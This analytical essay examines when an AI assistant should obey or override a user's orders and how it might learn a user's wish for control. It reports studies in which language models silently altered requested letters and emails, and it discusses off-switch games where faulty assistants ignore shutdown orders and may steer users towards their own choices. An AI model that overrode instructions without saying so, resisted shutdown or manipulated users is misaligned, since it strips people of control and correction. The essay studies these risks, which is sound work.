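The predictions improved a great deal when the model had a few of the person's own decisions. Without any, it was slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicts "share", which would have been right 69 per cent of the time but would have granted every request that people refused. The combined model could reach 94.4 per cent accuracy by predicting only when it was most confident, but that left about three-quarters of the requests for the user to decide.

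The model was much less accurate for some people than for others, averaging 97.6 per cent for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7 per cent for the fifth it predicted worst. One user generally shared data about travel, health and her home but refused to share data about finance, shopping and her social life. The model was right about her only 49.0 per cent of the time, apparently because it applied her answers about one group of topics to the other. People in the worst-predicted fifth also received more wrong recommendations from similar users, and the combined model tended to follow a recommendation even when it was wrong.

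The data that Wu and colleagues used to train and test their models also omit many of the answers in which people kept the next decision for themselves, a limitation that matters more for inferring the wish to control. Wu and colleagues used only the "always" and "never" answers, but when the agent requested data it needed, more than half of the answers asked it to check again next time. They also left out participants who gave one of the two lasting answers in fewer than five scenarios. The models therefore predict what people would permit.

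### Pulling an estimate towards the group

Partial pooling is a simpler way to use information about other people. It combines a person's own average with the average of a group:

pooled estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w depends on how much evidence there is about the person. If n is the number of observations of her, and r is the variance of the noise in one observation divided by the variance between people, the best weight is

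w = n / (n + r)

The weight on her own average rises with the number of observations and falls as they get noisier. The guess of 0.91 for the driver's film came from the same formula, with one observation and r equal to 3.

Here is an invented case. Suppose the average K in a group is 67 points, and four observations of one woman average −100, which means that she would give up 100 points to avoid choosing. If r is 4, the two averages get equal weight:

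0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 67 = −16.5

The assistant would treat someone who is clearly averse to choosing as nearly indifferent. The estimate improves only slowly if further observations keep averaging −100.

| Observations | Weight on her own average | Pooled estimate of K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 34 |
| 4 | 50% | −16.5 |
| 12 | 75% | −58 |
| 36 | 90% | −83 |

After one observation, the assistant would conclude that she likes to choose. Even after four, it could misjudge whether she wants to make a particular decision. Suppose she expects her own choice to be 50 points better than the assistant's, so B is 50. If her true K is −100, B + K is −50 and she would rather let the assistant decide. But the assistant, which estimates K at −16.5, would calculate 33.5 and hand the decision back to her.

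Pooling still makes sense across many users, because an average of −100 from four noisy observations may be partly luck. In this example, using only each person's own average would produce errors as large overall as using only the group average. Combining the two averages would cut the average squared error in half. Pooling helps most when the assistant has only a few noisy observations of each person and the members of the group are fairly similar.

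Pooling misjudges people who really are unusual. If K follows a normal distribution and pooling gives equal weight to the person's own average and the group average, its expected squared error is larger than that of the person's own average for anyone more than 1.7 standard deviations from the group average, or about one person in twelve. Overall accuracy can hide this because the gains for everyone else outweigh the losses for these people.

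The calculation also assumes that people form a single cluster around the average. If some people in a group love choosing and others hate it, the average might describe nobody, and the assistant would do better to estimate which cluster a user belongs to. A few extreme values can also distort an average. In the online experiment by Freundt and colleagues, where about a quarter of people were averse to choosing, the average K was well above the median, so pooling towards it would have raised most people's estimates.

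The choice of group also matters, as it did when the average Japanese adult looked, by German standards, unusually willing to give up control. A narrower group, such as frequent flyers who use the same assistant, may resemble the user more closely, but its average will be less precise because it contains fewer people. No choice of group solves the problem posed by the user in the data-sharing study whose answers depended on the topic. An assistant could pool her estimates separately for each topic, but it would need enough observations of her on every topic.

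### When the person has changed

The discussion so far assumes that K stays the same while the assistant collects evidence. Suppose a traveller's K was 50 for her first 40 bookings, then fell to −50 after she had a child and no longer had time to compare flights. An assistant that gives every booking equal weight would still estimate her K at 30 after ten more bookings, and the estimate would take another 30 bookings to reach zero.

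The assistant could instead give each booking 10 per cent less weight than the one after it. Its estimate would then be about −15 after ten new bookings. But however long the record, the estimate would never become more reliable than a plain average of about 19 observations. A designer also can't choose the right rate of forgetting without knowing how often people change. At first, a lasting change looks just like an exception, such as one tired Friday evening.

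Old evidence does more harm if the assistant uses it to resist an order that reflects the change. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested whether language models do this. Each model first spent ten rounds discussing a personnel decision with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. The executive then ordered something that went against the conversation, such as an email offering Alex his job back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the requested text in 4 of its 45 trials and GPT-5.5 in all 45, with four other models in between. When Yang gave five of the models the same orders without any earlier conversation, they complied in all 130 trials.

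Even when the models wrote the text, they did not always follow the order. Of the 197 texts they produced after a conversation, 71 contained changes the executive had not requested, mostly apologies or softer wording. In another scenario, a founder talked through a planned stock market listing, decided to keep the company private, and asked for an email telling the board. Nine of 90 responses did what the founder wanted. In 36 others, the model wrote an email that only paused or delayed the listing.

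Yang then examined how this kind of override affects people in an experiment with 360 participants. Each wrote a letter promoting an investment in a start-up with the help of an assistant whose replies Yang had scripted. Later in the story, another investor pulled out. All participants chose to withdraw their own money and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant instead wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and did not point out the difference.

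Forty-five of the 60 (75.0 per cent) sent the suspension letter, seven sent a cancellation letter, and eight sent nothing. When the assistant obeyed, 88.3 per cent of participants sent the cancellation. Those who received the suspension letter were no more likely than those whose assistant had obeyed to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision.

Some of the 45 participants who sent the suspension letter may have been happy with the result, since 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment. The other 11 said they still wanted to cancel. But Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so we can't tell from their answers whether they had noticed the change, agreed with it, or adjusted their view to fit what they had done. Many participants wavered even when the assistant obeyed, with 43.3 per cent saying at the end that they preferred suspension.

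The experiment used one imaginary investment, and participants could request changes to the letter but could not edit it. Yang also tested histories within a single conversation, not a memory built up over months. A longer record might give an assistant more reason to doubt a sudden change, but it would also contain more evidence that may be out of date.

Asking first also had a drawback. In another version, the assistant asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view before it wrote the letter. Every letter participants then sent was a genuine cancellation, but only 60.7 per cent of participants sent one. Some of those who stopped may have been glad of the chance to reconsider, and others may have given up.

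## Whether learning the wish for control brings the old errors back

Researchers recommended obedience because assistants misjudge what people want, and an assistant that learns K has one more thing to misjudge. It would use K to decide when to override. An override improves the outcome by G but takes away the value of having decided, so the person is better off overall only when

G > K

The assistant doesn't know G or K, so it overrides when its estimate of G is higher than its estimate of K, and either estimate can be wrong. Leaving K out of the model doesn't avoid this problem, because the assistant then behaves as if K were zero for everyone.

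### One order in numbers

Suppose an assistant could override a traveller's order and get her a flight that is 2 units better (G), but having her order carried out is worth 5 units to her (K). The override would leave her 3 units worse off. On other occasions G is 8, so an override would leave her 3 units better off. The assistant's estimates of G and K are right on average, and each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2.

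| Assistant | Overrides when G is 2 (wrong) | Overrides when G is 8 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores K | 84% | Almost always |
| Knows K | 7% | 93% |
| Learns K, with an estimate that is right on average | 14% | 86% |
| Learns K, with an estimate that is 3 too low on average | 50% | 98% |
| Always obeys | 0% | 0% |

If an assistant ignores K, it overrides the person whenever it estimates that G is above zero, which happens 84 per cent of the time when the true G is 2. If it knows K, it wrongly overrides only when it overestimates G by more than 3. If it has to learn K as well, the errors in its two estimates have a combined standard deviation of about 2.8, and wrongful overrides double from 7 to 14 per cent.

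Learning K is better than obeying only if an override would be right often enough. Every mistake in this example loses the traveller 3 units. The assistant that learns K without bias errs 14 per cent of the time whether G is 2 or 8, losing an average of 0.43 units per order. The obedient assistant never errs when G is 2 and always errs when G is 8. Learning K is therefore better if G is 8 for more than about one order in seven. The threshold rises to one in three if the estimate of K is 3 too low, and to nearly one in two if the assistant ignores K. A traveller who almost never orders the wrong flight would do better with an assistant that obeys.

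The example makes the assistant look more reliable than it would be, because it considers only one alternative flight. A real assistant compares many flights and picks the one with the highest estimate, which is often one it has overrated. Suppose ten other flights are each 2 units better than the one she ordered, and the assistant's errors about them are independent. Even if it knows that K is 5, there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one estimate exceeds 5, compared with 7 per cent for a single alternative.

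### Missing features

K, a person's wish for control, was a feature missing from the original model. Adding it fixes that omission, but K varies between decisions, and the assistant may lack the features that explain why.

Suppose the traveller's K is 1 for work trips and 5 for visits to her family, and three-quarters of her trips are for work. An assistant that doesn't record the purpose of a trip will come to estimate K at the average, 2. That is 3 too low for family visits, so when G is 2 it will wrongly override about half of her orders for those visits. More evidence won't help, because its estimate of the average is already correct.

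Gaps in the assistant's model of flights can also distort its estimate of K. Suppose it overrides an order for the 6:10 and the traveller switches back because of a funeral the assistant doesn't know about. It may conclude that she likes to decide. Its estimate of K is then too high, which makes it more obedient. Milli and colleagues found that superfluous features also made an assistant more obedient, because they let it explain more of a person's orders. K similarly lets it explain reversals and refusals to delegate that would otherwise look like mistakes.

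Too much obedience is the safer error in their view, but the traveller misses some better flights and has to answer questions she would rather leave to the assistant.

The assistant can also underestimate someone's wish for control when it misunderstands why she delegates. A woman who hands over ten bookings while looking after a sick parent may seem to have little wish to choose. If the assistant has no feature for her circumstances, it will keep the low estimate once she has time again.

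### A noise error that used to be harmless

The second old error was a wrong assumption about how noisy a person's orders are. It did no harm to an assistant that uses maximum likelihood, because it scaled all the weights by the same factor.

Once K is in the model, the size of the weights matters too. Take the order where G is 2 and K is 5, and suppose the assistant learns G from orders and K from the discounts she has refused. If it assumes three times the true noise in her orders, its weights will be three times too large and it will estimate G at 6. It will still estimate K at 5 from the discounts, so it will override her.

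If the assistant had learned both quantities from the same behaviour, it would have tripled K too, and the comparison would have been correct. But orders that the assistant always follows contain no information about K, so it has to learn K from other behaviour, such as delegation choices or responses to prompts. People may be far more careless about those than about their orders.

Users of the programming agent Claude Code, for example, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that reviewing can become habitual. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

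Suppose a noisily rational user approves 97 per cent of an assistant's prompts. If she considers every prompt, that rate implies that she values approving over refusing by about 3.5 times β, the measure of her noise. If she reads only one prompt in ten and approves the others automatically, she must be approving 70 per cent of those she reads, and the difference is only 0.85 times β. An assistant that assumed she read everything would overstate her satisfaction about fourfold, and might take that estimate as a reason to stop asking her.

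### A prior that orders cannot correct

In the original model, a biased prior usually does little lasting harm, because each order shifts the assistant's beliefs towards the truth. Orders don't correct a biased prior over K, however many the assistant carries out.

Delegation choices provide evidence only about the sum B + K. Ann, who likes to decide, has a K of 2.39, while Beth has a K of zero but overrates her own skill. Both keep 80 per cent of their bookings, which implies that B + K is 1.39. If the assistant starts out expecting both B and K to be near zero, with equal uncertainty about each, it will split the total equally and estimate K at 0.69 for both women. Watching them make more such choices will not change the split.

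Now each of them orders a flight, and the assistant correctly judges another flight to be one unit better. Since 1 is more than 0.69, the assistant overrides both orders. Beth gains one unit, but Ann ends up 1.39 units worse off.

If the designer had given K three times the variance of B in the prior, the assistant would have estimated K at 1.04 and obeyed both women. Ann would have kept control of her choice, but Beth would have missed the better flight. Either way, the prior determined the outcome, because the evidence fits both women equally well.

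A prior can also exclude the true value. If a designer assumes that nobody's K is below zero, the assistant will never learn that some people dislike choosing and would be glad to be rid of a decision.

### Why the early-order test misses K

The test that Milli and colleagues designed to catch missing features before they do harm can't detect a missing K. It uses only orders from a period in which the assistant obeys every one, and K has no influence on those orders. The assistant will therefore pass the test equally often whether the traveller's K is zero or 50.

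The assistant then begins to act on its estimate, and the second traveller finds out that it overrides her. Her orders may change as a result. For example, she may start naming flights that she thinks it will accept. But the test is over by then, and the assistant, using its model, would interpret the change as a new taste in flights.

Carey pointed out that an assistant protected against some kinds of error can still ignore correction because of others. The assistant in his example passed the test although it confused two actions. An assistant without K has a similar problem, because it can't distinguish an 11:00 flight that the traveller ordered from one that it imposed on her.

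### How a low estimate protects itself

So far, the errors in K have been no worse in kind than the original ones. But K also affects how much the assistant learns next.

If the assistant thinks a person strongly wants to decide, it will keep offering her decisions, and her answers will soon show if the estimate is too high. If it thinks her wish is weak, it will offer her few decisions and learn little from the decisions it makes itself. In the earlier pooling example, it took 12 observations of a person before her own average outweighed the group's by three to one. An assistant that asks about every booking collects those in 12 bookings, whereas one that asks about every tenth needs 120. For someone who books two flights a month, 12 bookings take six months and 120 take five years.

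So even if the assistant's first estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the errors that last will mostly be underestimates. They most harm people who care a great deal about deciding for themselves but whose early behaviour happened to suggest otherwise.

People can still object when the assistant overrides them, but they often don't. In Yang's experiment, the assistant changed some participants' cancellation letters to ask for a suspension instead, and three-quarters of those participants sent the letter unchanged. An assistant that counts silence as consent would have recorded most of them as satisfied.

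A change of default can have the same effect on many users at once. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans, which spares users most of the approval prompts. The company says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. At business customers that adopted it, users of auto mode also submit about 25 per cent more batches of code changes, although more productive programmers may be more likely to choose it.

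These are reasons to think G is positive, but they don't show how much users valued the decisions they no longer make. A user who wants the prompts can set a different default, but a designer can learn very little from a user who never changes the setting.

### Losing the means of correction

A person's orders express what she wants, and they are also one of her main ways to correct the assistant's misunderstandings. If the assistant underestimates K, it gives less weight to her orders, including the ones that would have corrected its other errors.

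The funeral example shows how much this can matter. The assistant estimates G for the 11:00 flight at +1, when the true value is −50. If it correctly puts K at 2, it obeys, and the traveller gets to the funeral. If it puts K at 0.5, which is 1.5 too low, it acts on its error of 51 in G and overrides her, and she loses 50 units as well as her say.

A reasonable estimate of K therefore spares a person the annoyance of losing a decision, and also gives them a margin of safety whenever the assistant is wrong about the outcome but expects only a modest improvement.

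But that protection should not depend on K, because K leaves out the value of being able to correct the assistant. Someone who doesn't care at all who picks her flights still needs to reach the funeral. If the assistant correctly learns that her K is zero and starts ignoring her orders, she loses her protection against its mistakes without having said that she didn't want it.

### What a rough model can predict

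In *Corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2017) gave a reason to be more hopeful. He argued that an assistant can learn that people want it to be corrigible even when it is wrong about much else they want. A corrigible assistant helps people notice and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

He proposes an assistant that serves a person's short-term preferences, meaning roughly what she would want it to do next. She wants it to switch off when she presses the off button, so it does, without needing to work out whether her pressing the button is evidence that its plan was bad.

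One version of such an assistant predicts how happy she would be with each action it considers. It might misjudge which flights she likes and still predict correctly that she would object to being lied to. Christiano thinks that telling whether a plan would mislead someone is easy compared with coming up with a clever deception. He also expects the predictions to improve as systems become more capable, and he expects developers to learn how reliable the predictions are long before the stakes become very high.

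Christiano adds that mistakes of this kind may shrink over time. Even an assistant with a rough idea of her preferences can work out that she would like it to understand them better, so it will help her improve its understanding. He compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to one side doesn't lead to a fall.

This would partly solve the problem of low estimates that prevent their own correction. An assistant trying to improve its estimate of K would keep offering the traveller some decisions even if it thought she didn't want to make them. But if it were already certain that her K was low, it would have no reason to test that estimate.

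### Deferring only as a means

Christiano contrasts his proposal with assistants that accept correction only because it helps them achieve something else. If such an assistant's long-term values differ slightly from a person's, it may come to see her corrections as an obstacle. He thinks this can also happen in the framework behind the obedience model and the off-switch game, where what the assistant infers about her values may differ slightly from what she would conclude on reflection. He considers such a difference quite likely because the assistant's model will inevitably be misspecified.

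Garber and colleagues showed that this kind of deference can disappear even without an error. In their version of the off-switch game, an assistant that observes everything the person observes has no incentive to wait for her decision. They found that trying to restore the incentive by giving the person more information or the assistant less can instead make the assistant defer less.

An advantage of learning K is that the assistant can have a reason to obey even when it is certain which flight is better. In the off-switch game, an assistant that knew the other flight was 2 units better would have no such reason. With K in its model, it would still obey a traveller who valued her say at 5, because overriding her would take that value away however much it knew about the flights.

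### Assistants that ignore the order to stop

Carey's game with the sign error shows how much still depends on the rest of the system. In one version, the person can order the assistant to shut down before the result of the risky action comes in. The faulty assistant ignores the order because it estimates that shutting down would give up a large gain. It puts the action's value at either 2 or 54, when the true values are 2 and −50.

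Adding K to this game shows that a learned wish for control restrains an assistant only when it expects to gain less than K by carrying on. The faulty assistant expects to gain 28 on average, while an assistant without the error never expects to gain more than 2. If both put K at 5, or anywhere else between 2 and 28, the working assistant obeys every order to shut down and the faulty one obeys none. A serious fault can make the expected gain arbitrarily large.

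Carey also tried to repair the assistant by changing its reward for shutting down. In these games the designer has hard-coded the assistant to obey a shutdown order, but it can avoid reaching the point where she could give one. A large reward for shutting down stops the faulty assistant, but it also makes the working one shut itself down, which leaves it useless.

Carey then set the reward equal to what the assistant would have expected to earn from that point if it had carried on. This worked when avoiding the shutdown point left the assistant slightly worse off, but failed when avoiding it left the assistant slightly better off. He considered the second case just as realistic, since the assistant might find another use for the button's parts. The design offers little protection because it depends on such a small difference.

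K may cause a related problem, because it also attaches a value to deferring. If the designer credits the assistant with K whenever its action matches an order, the assistant can earn that credit by getting the traveller to order what it already meant to book. For example, it could list the 11:00 first, mention that the 6:10 is often late, and then book the 11:00 when she orders it.

Carey's assistants follow orders only when they expect a better result from doing so, except where the designer has hard-coded the response to a shutdown order. Christiano warned against assistants of this kind. An assistant that predicted its user's approval directly might have shut down despite the sign error, as long as the error didn't affect that prediction. If the error were in the prediction itself, the assistant would seek out whatever the user disliked. Christiano accepts that his argument applies mainly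 to situations like those in training, and that an assistant that learns to accept correction isn't adequately protected when that learning fails.

The 2026 essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* discusses a practical version of this difficulty. IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is the set of training methods that Christiano proposed for building such systems. An advanced AI might consider billions or trillions of plans, far too many for a person to judge. It therefore needs a learned substitute for her judgement, and the essay discusses what happens when the substitute's judgement differs from hers.

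The essay finds some support for Christiano's idea in human psychology. A man who prides himself on his honesty may refuse to trick someone he admires into thinking him honest, because he can imagine how that person would view the plan. An imagined judge can therefore restrain someone even when the real one would never find out. But as a commenter on the essay objected, nothing corrects the imagined judge if his approval drifts away from what is good. A learned K can drift in the same way once the assistant consults it instead of the traveller.

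### Whose preferences, and when

Christiano's argument relies on preferences that an assistant can predict easily. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) accepted that an assistant could learn to avoid obvious violations, such as threats, tricks and slanted information, but doubted that this would be enough. He gave the example of a valet whose elderly billionaire employer is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews.

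The billionaire asks for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which photos go on top. A representative selection seems fair. But suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows he also values flattery. Or suppose he is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremembers what he was like then. Then it is unclear whether the valet should keep the present man in control, the man he used to be, or the man he thinks he was.

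Armstrong concluded that an assistant can't settle such cases without working out what the person truly values. If it could do that, its willingness to accept correction would add little. He still thought weaker forms of correctability were useful while people learn to build safe systems.

In the discussion below the post, Christiano suggested a test in which the user asks the assistant what it is trying to achieve. If it says it wants to change her mind about something, she can tell it to stop. If it gives a misleading answer, further questions are likely to expose inconsistencies unless it constructs an elaborate set of lies, which would no longer be a subtle case.

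Armstrong replied that it is easy to mislead someone with true answers. The valet could say that he is doing his best to help his employer write the will. Wei Dai, another participant, described an assistant that answers every question honestly and argues very persuasively but has a biased understanding of ethics. The user would find nothing wrong but might still adopt values that she should not. Wei Dai worried that small errors like this could compound. Christiano agreed that the problem was real but considered it separate from correctability and less urgent.

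The term "short-term preferences" could mean what a person wants at the moment she presses the off button, or what she would want at that moment if she had thought it through. Christiano later said he meant the second. Wei Dai objected that an assistant might then conclude, rightly or wrongly, that on reflection she would want it to keep running, and resist her attempt to switch it off. Christiano allowed that designers might want to enforce correctability in every case, even where people would not prefer it on reflection, to guard against errors.

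That concession matters for K. An assistant that books the 11:00 because the traveller would have wanted it on reflection is overriding her order based on an estimate, which obedience was supposed to prevent. Her wish to be able to stop an assistant is easy to predict only if "wish" means what she wants when she gives the order. If it means what she would want on reflection, the assistant again has to estimate what is good for her.

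### Stopping and choosing

Christiano's argument is much stronger for stopping an assistant than for ordinary choices, partly because a large K can still exceed G when the assistant greatly underestimates it. Suppose that being able to stop the assistant is worth 20 units to a person, and the assistant puts it at 10 on average. With the same random errors as before and a true G of 2, it would ignore an order to stop about 0.2 per cent of the time. If it made the same proportional mistake about Ann, putting her K at 1.2 instead of 2.39, it would override her 47 per cent of the time when its flight was truly one unit better than hers.

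People also seem to agree more about stopping. In the experiment by Freundt and colleagues, more than a quarter of the participants would pay to avoid choosing, so an assistant can't assume that K is above zero. It is hard to imagine as many people paying for an assistant that ignores them when they tell it to stop. But none of the experiments on the price of control measured this, so the claim is based only on common sense.

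An order to stop is usually easy to recognise, too. The assistant needs to know only that the traveller told it to stop and that she is entitled to do so, as a toddler being driven to preschool would not be. It doesn't need to know whether she wants to avoid interference, likes giving orders or has a funeral to attend.

Almost none of this applies to whether she would like to compare three hotels herself on a Friday evening. Her wish for control may be weak, negative or different from last week's, and a small error in estimating it can lead the assistant to the wrong answer. Here the assistant faces all the difficulties of learning K, and a general argument about what people want from machines helps very little.

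Many orders fall somewhere between these cases. "Book the 6:10" may just be a choice of flight. If the assistant has just suggested the 11:00 and the traveller answers "No, book the 6:10", she is also correcting it. The assistant can tell the difference from its own previous message, without estimating how much she likes to be in control.

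## Deciding what the assistant should do when the estimate is uncertain

When an assistant can't tell whether a traveller would mind being overridden, it can obey her by default, act on its estimate, ask her, or follow a level of control she has set in advance. The choice depends mainly on how bad a mistake would be for her and how much trouble a question would be.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the traveller orders the 6:10 and the assistant knows that the 11:00 would be 3 units better for her, so G is 3. It is less sure of K, which is what having her order carried out is worth to her. There is a 70 per cent chance that K is 1 and a 30 per cent chance that it is 8. An override leaves her 2 units better off in the first case and 5 units worse off in the second, so on average it yields

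0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.1

Obeying yields 0. If the assistant first asks whether she would mind a change, and she answers accurately, it overrides her only when K is 1:

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4

The question is therefore worth asking if it takes less than 1.4 units of her time and attention. An assistant that kept only its average estimate of K, 3.1, would compare it with 3, obey, and find no value in asking.

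Asking is worth less when the assistant is more confident either way. The next table assumes that a question costs 0.5.

| Chance that K is 1 | Obey | Override | Ask first | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 1.65 | 1.40 | Override |
| 70% | 0 | −0.10 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 20% | 0 | −3.60 | −0.10 | Obey |

With this penalty, the assistant should ask whenever the chance that K is 1 is between 25 and 90 per cent. The range is wide because a wrongful override is so harmful.

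The assistant could instead ask about the flight: "The 11:00 looks better for you. Shall I book it?" If she agrees, she gets the better flight and has still made the decision herself, so she gains the full 3 units. Even if she agreed only half the time, asking would gain her 1.5 units on average, before subtracting the effort of answering. Asking also protects her when the assistant is wrong about G. A traveller on her way to a funeral would refuse the 11:00, but if she had only said that she doesn't mind changes, the assistant might book her on it. However, comparing two flights takes more effort than saying whether she minds changes.

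### When the questions become frequent

One question at 0.5 units is cheap, but twenty a day cost 10 units, and she may start to answer without reading. Suppose she approves every change that she doesn't read about. If she reads only one question in ten, the average value of asking falls from 1.4 to

0.1 × 1.4 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.05

which is far less than the question costs. She would do better with an assistant that simply obeyed. She may also leave a question unanswered. In Yang's experiment with the investment letters, many participants whose assistant asked first ended up sending nothing.

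Reusing an answer saves questions, but it helps only if K stays the same. If K is the same for ten bookings like the one above, asking once yields 13.5 units on average, and asking every time yields 9. If K instead varies independently from trip to trip, asking every time still yields 9, but asking once yields only about 0.3, because her first answer doesn't help the assistant predict K for the other nine trips. A designer therefore has to find out how stable people's answers are before deciding how long an assistant may rely on one.

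Questions also cost some people more than others. An assistant that asks everyone equally often will annoy people with a negative K most.

### Letting the person set the level

A person can answer many questions at once by setting a level of control in advance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles a user can have, with the agent acting more independently at each step.

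| User's role | Who does the work | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | She controls everything and must approve any action the agent suggests |
| Collaborator | Both plan and act | She can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and seeks her views | She can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
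| Approver | The agent, which contacts her only about obstacles and consequential actions | She approves or refuses, and can say beforehand which actions need approval |
| Observer | The agent alone | She can read its logs and switch it off |

An operator would search for flights herself while the assistant summarised the fare rules. An approver might hear from the assistant only when it was ready to pay, and an observer would find a ticket in her inbox. The observer can still stop the assistant, although she no longer makes choices or gives it further orders. A person's wishes don't always fit a single role. A traveller who wants to choose her flight and leave the rest to the assistant would be an operator for that step and an approver for the others.

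Feng and colleagues have the developer choose an agent's level of autonomy, and they treat this as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer could then let each user choose any level up to that limit.

The paper suggests finding an agent's level by running it first without help, then with increasing help until it passes a set standard. This measures how much involvement the agent needs, which may be less than a user wants. The paper acknowledges this difference, noting that people may find intrinsic value in doing some tasks themselves. It leaves open how to keep approvers from agreeing to everything, and warns that a misaligned agent might exploit their inattention to get risky actions approved.

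One level of control for every task would be too crude for most people. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) suggest that users sort tasks into tiers, for example by how sensitive the data is or whether the result can be undone, and decide which tiers an agent may handle alone. The researchers built an AI travel agent to show how this could work. Booking a weekend trip involves searching for flights, holding a hotel room, buying a non-refundable ticket and sending passport details to the airline. The platform also starts tracking fares and signs the user up for a newsletter.

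If the platform's default tiers count as her consent, four of these six actions go ahead without her approval. Under the rule Kochar and colleagues prefer, the agent must ask about any action she hasn't explicitly allowed, and if she isn't there to answer, it declines to act. That protects someone who never looked at the settings. But the agent may ask her as many as six questions about one weekend away, and she could lose a fare if she is asleep. Kochar and colleagues warn that too many controls could tire people as cookie banners have. They showed that such a system can be built, but did not test it with users.

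The same researchers examined the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies. They found 788 settings and actions that let someone stop or limit what a product does, but the documentation gave the default for only 40 per cent of them. For opt-outs that require a request to the company, the share was 19 per cent. Most of these controls concern privacy, and the researchers didn't test whether they work as documented. Still, a person who leaves a setting alone hasn't endorsed its default if they can't find out what that default is.

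People may also want the system to do some of the adjusting. In *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 18 graduate students, who used ChatGPT for a writing or programming task. The students worked first without help and then with ChatWise, a browser extension that comments on a student's prompts to encourage more independent thinking. They then redesigned ChatWise in groups.

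The ChatWise extension was meant to protect the students' control over their own learning, but it sometimes got in their way. It warned one student about asking for direct help when he had finished his program and wanted ChatGPT to fix only a small formatting error. Another student followed ChatWise's advice to break a problem into smaller steps, and it still flagged the requests as too direct.

Most participants wanted the guidance to adapt automatically to their knowledge and the task, and they also wanted to control how it adapted. One group proposed a setting for the student's level of experience, plus like and dislike buttons that the system would learn from. Another wanted settings that students could update over time for the detail, tone and format of the comments.

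This is weak evidence about users in general. The participants came from one university and had a background in related subjects, such as AI or interface design. The researchers also gave them cards with design ideas, including customisation by the learner, which may have encouraged such proposals. Nobody has yet tested whether the redesigned versions would satisfy the participants.

### Whether a setting is an order or evidence

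The group that combined a setting with like and dislike buttons did not resolve which signal the system should rely on when the two conflict. For example, a student might describe herself as experienced but keep liking the basic explanations. A traveller's setting can also disagree with her behaviour.

An assistant could treat the setting as an order and follow it until she changes it. If she chooses the wrong setting, she is worse off every time it applies. Suppose again that G is 3. If her K is 1 but she chose "always follow my orders", she misses out on 2 units each time. If her K is 8 but she chose "change my orders when you find something better", she loses 5 units each time.

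Alternatively, the assistant could treat the setting as evidence about K. Suppose that nine times in ten, people choose the setting that fits them. Once the traveller picks "always follow my orders", the chance that her K is 1 falls from 70 to 21 per cent, and the assistant obeys, just as it would if the setting were an order.

The difference appears later, for example if she delegates ten bookings while she looks after a sick parent and the assistant considers this behaviour ten times as likely from someone whose K is 1. The chance that her K is 1 then rises to 72 per cent, and the assistant starts to override her explicit instruction for an expected gain of about 0.05 units per order. If her K is actually 8, each override leaves her 5 units worse off.

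Treating settings as evidence helps people who chose badly, since the assistant can learn from their later behavior and correct for the mistake. But it can't reliably distinguish them from people who chose well and then behaved unusually. Someone in the second group has no clear way to stop the assistant from overriding her setting, because it treats her repeating the setting as only one more piece of evidence.

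A setting she chose deliberately should therefore count as an order about what the assistant may do without her. The assistant can still use its estimate to suggest a change: "You left your last ten bookings to me. May I also change flights that you've named?" She loses 0.5 units by being asked, but recovers more than that on the next order if her answer corrects a setting that was losing her 2 units per order. If she says no, the assistant keeps the setting.

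A person's stated preference should override the assistant's estimate, whether they asked for more control or less. If a woman has asked the assistant not to bother her with choices of hotel, it shouldn't start asking again because it estimates that she likes to choose. For tasks her settings don't cover, they are only evidence of what she wants. Her preference for flights is a reasonable first guess for trains but a poor one for medical appointments.

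### Designs that do not learn deference

All four policies leave some decisions to an estimate, unless the assistant always obeys or always asks. Some researchers would rather build deference in, so that no estimate can remove it. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five objectives in order of priority:

1. wait for the person's approval before acting
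2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid actions that close off later options
5. do the task well

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these objectives, and the weights are far enough apart that a lower objective can't outweigh a higher one. Suppose they are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1, and that the task can never be worth more than 10 units or less than −10. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective and acting without approval scores −1, so waiting gains 200 points. Truthfulness also runs from −1 to +1 and the fourth objective from −1 to 0, so the most that waiting could lose on the last three objectives is

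2 × 60 + 1 × 50 + 20 × 1 = 190

Waiting doesn't interfere with the off switch, so nothing is lost there. An assistant that is certain the 11:00 is 10 units better will still propose it and wait. The calculation doesn't include K, so underestimating K can't cause wrongful overrides.

Garber and colleagues showed that deference in the off-switch game can depend on what the assistant and the person each know. In Nayebi's design, deference is independent of both this knowledge and how rational the person is.

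In practice, some of the objectives would have to be learned, and learning introduces errors. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the chance of the assistant acting without approval, lying or closing off options grows at most in proportion to the errors in its objectives and its planning. The guarantee for a series of decisions is much narrower, because the paper's conditions imply that the assistant must value a reward one step later at less than a ninth of the same reward now. An assistant that plans a trip weeks ahead is unlikely to meet that condition.

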